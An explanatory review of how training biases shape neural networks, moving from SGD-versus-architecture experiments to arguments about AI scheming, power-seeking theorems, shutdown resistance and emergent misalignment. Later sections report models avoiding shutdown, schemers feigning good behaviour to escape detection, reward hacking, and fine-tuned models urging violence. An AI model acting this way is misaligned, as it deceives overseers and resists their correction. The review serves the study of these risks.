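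Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found that the proportion of trained networks that learned a given function was close to that function's posterior probability. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step, and counted how often each function appeared. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same answers on a set of test examples. The tasks included recognising handwritten digits and judging whether film reviews were positive. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD found functions from the tiny, mostly simple group with the highest probabilities. The researchers concluded that the architecture is the main source of the bias, and that the optimiser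 and its settings have second-order effects.

Their estimate of the posterior, however, relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Chiang and colleagues avoided it in 2022 by sampling real networks. Their "guess and check" method drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. After an adjustment for the size of the weights, these networks did about as well on new data as SGD-trained ones with a similar loss. Chiang and colleagues also concluded that the optimiser was secondary.

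In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment and traced the result to the size of the starting weights. They trained on 16 MNIST images of handwritten 0s and 7s, using 2,000 copies of a small image-recognition network for each method. Chiang and colleagues had drawn the starting weights evenly from between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. With weights that large, a network's loss becomes tiny as soon as its answers are right, so training practically stops. SGD then averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check did not improve, because scaling the weights of a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications.

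Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the data, and SGD improved almost all of them. Widening the layers improved the networks trained with SGD but left those found by guess-and-check about the same, so the gain from width came from the optimiser. Adding layers made the guess-and-check networks worse, and the SGD networks either got worse too or stayed about the same, so Peleg and Hein attributed that effect to the architecture.

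The guess-and-check experiments used at most 32 training images because the method becomes impractical beyond that. Random yes-or-no guesses get all 16 images right about once in 65,000 tries and all 32 right about once in four billion. With ten classes instead of two, the odds are one in 10^30 for 30 images. Random networks don't guess quite at random, but the number of tries needed still grows exponentially with the number of images.

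A different method gave the opposite result on larger datasets. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used techniques from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. This volume is analogous to entropy in physics, which measures how many microscopic arrangements produce a state. The study covered four tasks and networks of up to a million weights. Typical networks with a low training loss generally matched or beat networks trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it faded when the layers were 1,000 units wide.

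*The Grokked Illusion* (2026), a follow-up, looked for differences that an ordinary test would miss. Networks that had learned modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, were made to memorise new data full of errors. Those sampled from the high-entropy region kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, dropped to about 75%. Two methods can therefore produce networks that perform equally well at first but differ in how well they retain their skills during further training.

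### Measuring the gap as the data grow

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very little data and Yang and colleagues much more, and they tested dataset sizes in between. They used networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1. A network with *N* weights then has exactly 2^*N* possible settings, so volume can be measured by counting settings. Even their smallest network had 75,958 weights, and its number of possible settings has almost 23,000 digits, far too many to check one by one. They therefore used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics for estimating how many arrangements of a system have a given property, to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy.

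The algorithm takes a random walk through the networks:

1. It flips a few weights at random, usually between three and nine.
2. It measures the new network's accuracy on the training and test images.
3. It compares its current estimates for the two pairs of accuracies. If the new pair looks rarer, it always accepts the change. If the new pair looks, say, four times as common, it accepts the change one time in four.
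4. It raises the estimate for the pair where it ends up by a fixed factor, which makes it less likely to return there.

The walk therefore tends to move towards pairs that the algorithm has underestimated. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, the algorithm reduces the factor and continues, until the corrections are negligible. Several walks ran at once on overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally swapped networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

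The researchers used the final estimates to find the most common test accuracy among networks that classified every training image correctly. A network sampled at random from this group would almost always have close to that accuracy, because the number of networks drops steeply at higher and lower accuracies. The researchers compared this accuracy with that of binary-weight networks they had trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent.

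They used three architectures. The base model had one layer of small image filters followed by a layer of 64 units. The deeper model had a second layer of filters, for 76,282 weights in total, and the wider model had 128 units instead of 64, for 151,862. They trained each on 30, 300 and 600 images, from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Each cell below shows the test accuracy of random sampling, then of gradient descent, and the gap between them in percentage points:

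| Data and model | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 58.7 (30.2) | 66.6, 83.2 (16.6) | 75.0, 88.5 (13.5) |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 55.2 (25.7) | 70.5, 78.8 (8.3) | 72.9, 85.5 (12.6) |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 59.5 (28.6) | 68.7, 84.1 (15.4) | 77.1, 89.0 (11.9) |
| Fashion, base | 31.7, 58.8 (27.1) | 62.1, 76.5 (14.4) | 67.3, 76.4 (9.1) |
| Fashion, deeper | 32.4, 53.6 (21.2) | 61.5, 72.8 (11.3) | 65.6, 71.0 (5.4) |
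| Fashion, wider | 33.4, 61.2 (27.8) | 62.0, 77.5 (15.5) | 68.1, 79.6 (11.5) |

The gap is much smaller at 600 images than at 30 in every row. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase, which would reconcile the two earlier results. For the deeper model on MNIST, however, the gap did rise from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images, but this may be noise, because accuracy in those runs varied by four to six points. Training with small batches generally left smaller gaps (27.4, 11.7 and 6.7 points for the base model on MNIST).

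The conclusion also depends on the unit of measurement. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the base model's random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the trained ones at 30 images, 2.0 times as many at 300 and 2.2 times as many at 600, so by that measure the optimiser's advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST the same ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So even in these small experiments, the split between architecture and optimiser changes with the amount of data, the task and the way of counting.

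Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that binary weights and small networks differ from ordinary practice. Their largest training set was 1% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, and their largest network had about 150,000 weights, compared with the billions in a language model. The gap could keep shrinking until it is negligible at full scale, or it could level off at a few points, and the results in the table are consistent with both. Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation, and regard the volume effect as a consequence of simplicity bias. Whether a network "generalises well" depends on the chosen test, whereas P(*f*) depends only on the architecture and how the weights are drawn.

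### Changing the bias by changing the architecture

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that simplicity bias depends on ordinary design choices, so developers have some control over it. They drew random weights for many architectures, fed each network a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern in three ways, including how well it compressed. A smooth gradient counts as simple, and a pattern like television static counts as complex.

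Almost all the random networks with ReLU units produced simple patterns, regardless of depth or weight size. With some other units, such as those based on the sine function, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard range, removed the effect of large weights. Residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, raised complexity. The width of the network did not affect complexity.

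Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, combine several of these components. With random weights they still produced simple sequences, and Teney and colleagues could shift this bias toward simplicity by changing the components. They also found that the complexity of an architecture's random functions correlates strongly with that of its trained functions, so the choice of architecture still matters during training.

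A network built to have no preference between smooth and jagged functions could learn by gradient descent, but it was practically useless because nothing made it fill the gaps between examples in one way rather than another. A bias towards more complex functions helped on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where the right answer changes abruptly as the inputs change. Such a bias can also discourage a network from relying on an easy but misleading clue in its training data.

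### Fixed, given which choices

For a given architecture and way of drawing the weights, P(*f*) is a mathematical fact, like the 1/8 in the perceptron's table. Researchers can improve their estimates of it but can't change it. The behaviour of trained networks is also fixed once the optimiser, its settings, the loss and the data are specified too. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, changing only the scale of the starting weights changed SGD's test accuracy by almost 13 points. A claim about "gradient descent" that leaves out such settings is therefore too imprecise to state a fixed fact.

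Simplicity bias is not fixed across all architectures, since Teney and colleagues could reduce or remove it. How much this hurts performance depends on how well simple answers work for the task.

The bound on P(*f*) holds for any architecture with a short description, so no such architecture can make a function with a very long description common under random weights. A designer could get round this by building the desired function into the network, which would make the network's description long too. But the designer would have to write that function down, and nobody can do that for "do what people intend". Training has to find such behaviour from examples, and whether the functions it favours match developers' goals remains a further question.

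## Arguments from training bias to the goals a system acquires

Training can reward the right behaviour and still leave a system with the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the inductive bias of the training method determined which goal the agent learned.

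The CoinRun error is easy to spot because the agent goes wrong as soon as the coin moves. Scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue another goal later, would be much harder to spot. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, reserves the word for systems that do this to gain power for themselves or for other AI systems. A schemer must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current "episode" (the period over which training rewards results), and expect good performance now to help it later, typically because poor performance would lead the training process to change its goals. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, but it wants as many paperclips as possible over all time. The model collects the coins anyway, and further tests may not reveal its actual goal because it has a reason to pass them.

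Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model trained by ordinary methods, if it pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. Much of his argument depends on how many goals could lead to scheming.

### Counting, simplicity and speed

The counting argument, which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger also made in 2022, goes as follows in Carlsmith's version:

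1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If developers reward gold coins, it must want gold coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can want almost anything in the long term, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because each of these goals gives it a reason to do well in training.
3. In this sense, there are more high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.
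4. Other things equal, training should therefore be expected to produce a schemer.

The claim that almost any long-term goal leads to scheming depends on whether scheming would work, not on training bias, and Carlsmith has doubts about whether it would. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him a better bricklayer. He might end up caring about bricks. Training might likewise keep changing a schemer's goals however well the schemer performs, in which case scheming would not protect those goals. Developers can also make scheming less attractive, for example by making escape harder.

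The step from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer" assumes that training picks goals roughly in proportion to their number. Carlsmith doesn't accept this assumption as it stands. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still eat Mexican food every night because he prefers it. A strong enough training bias could outweigh even an enormous ratio. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal that earns high reward, and each step of gradient descent could halve the number of remaining candidates. A hundred steps favoring non-schemers would cancel the ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. Carlsmith therefore gives most weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial credence until someone finds a reason why training would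 avoid it.

The simplicity argument assumes that training favours simple models, rather than treating the bias as unknown. As Carlsmith reports it, Hubinger's version divides a model into three parts: a picture of the world, a procedure for finding good actions, and a goal. Hubinger assumes that the first two are equally complex in every model, so only the goal makes one model simpler than another. A schemer can have whichever long-term goal has the shortest description, while a model that follows instructions helpfully and honestly needs a more complicated goal. A bias toward simplicity would therefore favour the schemer.

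The premise that training favours simplicity is a claim about a fixed bias, and the experiments on small networks support something like it. But they measured the simplicity of a network's whole function, and nobody has shown that the bias acts on a separate "goal" inside a large model. Carlsmith also thinks the saving from a simpler goal would be tiny. If a model with a trillion weights devotes at most 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. A schemer needs such concepts anyway to understand what its trainers want, so a simpler goal saves only on specifying which concept the goal "points" to. Fifty binary digits can pick out any one of 2^50 concepts, so at one weight per digit the saving is at most about 50 weights.

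Whether 50 is a small saving depends on how simplicity matters. If simple goals help only by freeing weights for other uses, 50 weights in a trillion are negligible. But in the bound on random networks, a function's maximum probability falls exponentially with the length of its description. If training halved a goal's probability for every extra digit, saving 50 digits would make a goal about a million billion times as likely. Carlsmith distinguishes these two possibilities and sees little reason to think that training favours simplicity that strongly for its own sake. He also notes the odd prediction that a strong preference for simplicity would produce hydrogen maximisers, even from training that was all about gold coins, if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal.

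The speed argument counts against scheming because a schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal and keep checking whether the time has come to act. Carlsmith supposes that a model can perform 10,000 computing steps in sequence for each input and that deciding to play along takes ten of them. Scheming then uses 0.1% of the model's computation. Even by the generous estimate, a simpler goal saves only 0.0001% of the model's weights, a share a thousand times smaller. He concludes that the speed disadvantage probably outweighs the simplicity benefit, but that random variation in training could matter more than either.

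How strongly training penalises extra reasoning depends on the method, which developers can change. They can put models under time pressure or make them plan in text that people can read. Hubinger is pessimistic about this approach. According to Carlsmith, he expects larger models, which can do more computation, to favour simple algorithms that run for a long time.

### An argument that proves too much

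Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody of the counting argument. A network that has learned a task properly must compute something fairly specific, while one that has only memorised its training examples can give any output on other inputs. There are more ways to memorise than to learn, so by the same reasoning training should produce networks that memorise.

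Networks have been trained to add two numbers of up to four digits using 992 example problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 problems right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are useless on new problems, but trained networks still learn to add.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to behave this way. These networks scored under 53% on new data in a two-way classification test, close to chance, while ordinary training on the same data produced a network that scored 98.5%. The bad networks' weights were often close to those of the good one.

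Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which treats all outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its answer depends on how the outcomes are divided. Dividing them into "schemer or not" gives a 50% chance of a schemer, while listing individual goals gives something close to 100%. A count therefore needs a measure, a rule for how much weight each possibility carries. In the two-input perceptron, for example, random weights make some functions far more likely than an even count would suggest. Carlsmith acknowledges the need for a measure in a footnote, where he describes his "count" as a loose stand-in for one.

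Some philosophers apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is explanatorily basic. Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument still fails under this restriction, because an AI system's goals are not basic. They think a trained model is a collection of context-dependent habits, and that "goal" is a label people use to summarise its behaviour. On this view, researchers should ask which behaviour the training data encourage instead of guessing at a hidden goal behind it.

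The parody defeats the strict argument, since it shows that training does not choose evenly among the functions that fit. It does less damage to the hazy version, partly because reasoning from ignorance can fail in one case and still be sensible in another. Someone who knows only that one of a town's thousand residents committed a murder would reasonably spread suspicion widely, even if similar reasoning had failed in an earlier case.

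The other reason is that a schemer, unlike a memoriser, would also add correctly on new problems. A model seeking paperclips would do so in training because wrong answers would lower its reward. So the fact that networks learn to add is evidence against memorising but little evidence against scheming. To extend the argument to schemers, one needs to know which property training is biased towards and whether schemers lack it. If the property is simplicity, the argument again depends on how simple different goals are. Belrose and Pope suggest some other properties. Networks tend towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can get away with misbehaving. They also think that long chains of if-then reasoning are hard to fit into deep networks, which behave like collections of shallower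 ones. These claims concern the right kind of bias, but they are brief suggestions, not measurements of scheming in any model.

### Rearranging the rewards

Some theorems make the counting argument more precise. They grew out of instrumental convergence, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, because these help achieve a wide range of final goals.

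Turner and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and each state has a reward. The theorems compare reward functions that permute the same rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can shut down, enter room A or enter room B, and must then stay there and collect that state's reward at every step. If the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them. The agent prefers shutdown in the two that give shutdown the 3, and prefers a room in the other four. The result is the same for any three different numbers.

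More generally, suppose the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after a second, and the agent can reach each set of futures only by taking the corresponding action. Then, for any starting set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown usually leads to a single future, so on "most" reward functions an optimal agent avoids it.

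The same paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures a state's power as the average future reward that the best policy could collect from it, scaled to a single step. If rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three rooms, the power is 3/4.

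These results concern agents that choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended them to many other ways of making decisions. Their version relies on the fact that changing an agent's parameters, such as its rewards, can easily redirect it from one choice to another. Neither paper models how training shapes the rewards an agent ends up with, and those rewards need not be a random rearrangement.

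Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, added training to the model. They define a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function that makes the agent's action the best one in each state it visited during training. They assume the agent is equally likely to learn any function in this set. After training, the agent arrives in a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and none of the states it can reach from there appeared in training. They treat shutdown as a state the agent enters only once, so it receives that state's reward once, whereas it can return to some other states repeatedly.

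Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can shut down or settle in one of three rooms. Staying in a room is worth ten times its reward, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the shutdown state has a reward of 50 and the rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, shutting down is worth 50 and the rooms are worth 10, 20 and 30, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the 50 and the 1 makes shutting down worth 1 and the first room worth 500, so the agent carries on. The swapped reward function is also in the training-compatible set, because the agent never visited any of these states in training, so the swap doesn't change the rewards it received there.

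Swapping the 50 with the 2 or the 3 gives two more functions that favour carrying on. Different shutdown-favouring functions never lead to the same swapped function, because the swapped room now has the highest of the four rewards, which identifies the swap to undo. So at least three functions avoid shutdown for every one that accepts it. With *n* states that the agent can revisit often enough, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the set avoid shutdown, which is 75% for three states and 99% for ninety-nine. More states meet this condition as γ approaches 1.

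The swap argument is a proof, so it holds for any agent that meets its conditions. One condition is equal likelihood, which Krakovna and Kramar list among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax or test.

### Is every compatible goal equally likely?

Thorstad (2026) rejects that assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, using the example of a person who comes across an unattended pet albino snake. Most people would walk away, although they have never been in that situation. If every reward function that fits past experience were equally likely, the chance of walking away would be at most a half, since each function that favours it has a counterpart that favours stealing the snake. Every extra bad option, such as killing the snake or using it to scare children, would lower the chance further. People do better because they have learned about theft in general. Thorstad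 argues that current AI models also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

Equal likelihood is false of neural networks, as the addition example shows. If every way of filling in the unseen cases were equally likely, training would teach a network nothing about them. But training can constrain what a network does in unseen cases without constraining it in the intended direction. The CoinRun agent, for example, generalised by going to the end of the level rather than to the coin. Thorstad therefore needs the further claim that models will usually generalise from their training to honouring urgent, well-explained shutdown requests.

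The evidence on this is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and continued between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models how to comply eliminated the resistance. Thorstad takes this as a sign that clear requests generally work. The models had a task to finish and caused no harm by continuing, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they resisted because of a lasting goal or were merely following the instruction to solve problems.

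How far good behaviour carries over depends on how different the new situation is. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, proved a guarantee for small differences. Suppose that in one environment every policy with regret at most ε shuts down in fewer than *N* steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy with regret at most ε/2 then shuts down in fewer than *N* + 1 steps, as long as it doesn't "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but can be left. If playing dead is possible, an arbitrarily small change can destroy the guarantee. To use the result, developers must know a reward function that the agent nearly maximises, and they don't know this for a possible schemer.

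### From useful to pursued

Other objections target the permutations themselves. Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then solve the problem by offering agents Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that counting sheep is much the same as being off, we can infer little about its choice from the number of states, and the original argument, which relies on that number, also loses its force.

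Thorstad also points out that an agent maximises its own rewards, not rearrangements of them. A person who would help an old lady across the street could in principle have had the opposite values, but that doesn't mean he came close to having them. Listing more crimes he might have committed adds rearrangements without making him more dangerous. The number of rearrangements matters only if the process that formed the agent could easily have produced them, which again depends on the training method's bias.

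Even if power would help with most goals, an agent need not pursue it. Thorstad says money would help with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe depends on agents wanting power strongly enough to disempower humanity for it. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that agents may tend to keep their options open but argued that disempowering people might close some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. According to Thorstad, Gallow showed that few goals remain instrumentally convergent without substantive assumptions about what an agent wants.

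*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is instrumentally convergent, but accepts that this may predict little about actual agents. It argues that agents are more likely to pursue power if they have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

### The fact that would settle the dispute

Suppose developers trained a model many times, changing only the random starting weights, and kept only the runs that produced a goal-directed, high-reward model that understood its situation. Some share of these models would be schemers. That share is a conditional fact about the training method, fixed once the architecture, data, rewards and settings are. People have attempted to infer it from the number of possible goals that would lead to scheming (the counting argument) and from the biases of training (the simplicity and speed arguments).

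Researchers used thousands or millions of runs to study small networks, but twelve independent runs could indicate whether the share that produce schemers is large or small. If the share were 25%, all twelve runs would avoid schemers only about 3% of the time. If it were 1%, they would do so about 89% of the time. Twelve runs of a leading model would be very expensive, but a larger obstacle is identifying the schemers when all twelve models behave well, as a schemer has every reason to do.

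Carlsmith suggests looking for schemers by setting traps that resemble chances to escape, by examining models' internal workings, and by deliberately building schemers to practise on. If a trap catches nothing, there may be no schemer, or the schemer may have recognised the trap. Examining a model's internals avoids this problem, but researchers would have to recognise a long-term goal among billions of weights, and Thorstad notes that even current systems remain hard to interpret. Calculating the share from theory would require knowing how long a goal's description is inside a real network and how strongly training favours short descriptions, and neither is known for a large model. Nobody can yet measure the share in large models, so estimates such as Carlsmith's 25% are degrees of belief about a fact that the training method already determines.

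## Experiments on how training data shapes a model's wider behaviour

Nobody can yet measure how often training produces a schemer, but researchers can measure a simpler tendency. They fine-tune a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with security holes, and then check how it behaves on other tasks. A model that misbehaves only on the trained task and a model that misbehaves everywhere would both fit the training data, so the experiment tests which of the two the training method favours. Repeating it with other data, instructions or models tests how far trainers can change the outcome.

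### From insecure code to violent advice

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the first of these experiments in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

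*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

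Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Nor did models fine-tuned on the same insecure answers when the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, so insecure code alone does not explain the effect. It seems to matter whether the code looks like an attempt to harm the user. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

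### How general the effect is

Researchers at OpenAI soon reproduced the result and extended it. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, whereas fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't be just the loss of that training.

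Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in four fields, it became misaligned in several of them. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so the rewards could not have described a villainous character in detail. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a character is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it. Some of the retrained models took on a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

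Very small changes to a model can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) recounts that Edward Turner and colleagues produced it by training on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. Domingues and colleagues note that a single adapter of the smallest possible kind was enough.

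The effect therefore went in the same direction across many fields, several families of models and two kinds of training, but its size varied. Wang and colleagues' insecure code, for example, caused less misalignment than their wrong advice. The form of the misbehaviour varied too. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets using the same procedure, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds of misbehaviour had increased. They trained each combination only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance. The spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour still looks like a common tendency of certain models and data, not a law of all neural networks.

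### Why the broad lesson can be easier to learn

A model with two adjustable numbers can illustrate why this happens. Suppose its harmfulness on a prompt is *g* + *mx*, where *x* is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for all others. Then *g* is a general tendency and *m* is an extra tendency on medical prompts. Both start at 0, and every training example is a medical prompt with a target harmfulness of 10. Any *g* and *m* that add up to 10 fit the data perfectly. Because *x* is always 1 in training, gradient descent raises both by the same amount at each step and ends at *g* = 5 and *m* = 5. The model is then half as harmful on cooking questions as on medical ones, although it was trained only on medical prompts. The purely narrow solution, *g* = 0 and *m* = 10, requires a larger overall change from the starting point, 10 compared with about 7.1 (the square root of 5² + 5²).

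Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) looked for the two solutions in real models. Dubiński and colleagues report that the study found distinct patterns of internal activity for broad and narrow misalignment, and that fine-tuning learns the broad one by default. The broad solution did better on measures of both efficiency, which is how little a solution has to change the model to fit the data, and stability, which is how well it survives disturbance. In the toy model, the gap between 7.1 and 10 is a difference in efficiency.

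In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training away from the general solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of the training steps. None of the schedules produced a clearly better-behaved model that had learned the advice equally well. They tested schedules on only one model and one dataset, but on this evidence, changing the schedule helps much less than changing the data.

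Researchers disagree about what a model learns when it learns the general solution. Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text, into 2.1 million simpler components. Ten of these had the most control over misalignment. Adding the strongest one, which they called the "toxic persona", to the original model's activations made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did something similar with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single component raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the text most closely linked to these components, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account,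 a model learns what villains are like during pretraining, and narrow fine-tuning moves it towards that character.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the model switches to a general evil character. In six open models, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness (−1 would be a perfectly inverse order). The original models showed no consistent pattern of this kind when told to be evil.

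Li and colleagues also rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as Python functions, and insecure code as ordinary advice, keeping the content the same. The code format produced far less misalignment than the advice format, with an average difference of 52.5%. Models trained on the two formats also had different internal signatures of misalignment. For example, removing the insecure-code signature from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own signature lowered the rate to 1.3%. A persona component can therefore control misalignment in many models without being the only mechanism behind it. Trainers can partly predict from the data how misalignment will spread, which gives them some warning of where to look for it.

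### Reward hacking and a changed instruction

The experiments so far used data that researchers had made bad on purpose. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a setting closer to a company's real training. Their models learned through reinforcement learning to reward hack, getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The models then misbehaved in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, standard RLHF safety training removed the misbehaviour from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks instead of just answering questions.

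Changing the wording of the training prompts worked better. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, then tested them without that instruction. Misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has started using the technique, called inoculation prompting, to train its Claude models. The instruction permits reward hacking and is meant to stop it from leading to other misaligned behaviour. The technique resembles the second control in the insecure-code experiment, in which training on the same bad code caused less misalignment when users had asked for it.

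Training on reward hacking affects a model's wider behaviour less consistently than training on bad advice does. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that hacked rewards on real coding tasks, it did not become broadly misaligned, although it deceived and undermined oversight more often.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied the technique in simpler cases in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which normally teaches the model both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" likewise greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in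 art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. In the toy model, suppose the instruction alone raises harmfulness on medical prompts from 0 to 8. Training then has to add only 2 instead of 10, and the general tendency *g* rises by at most 1 instead of 5.

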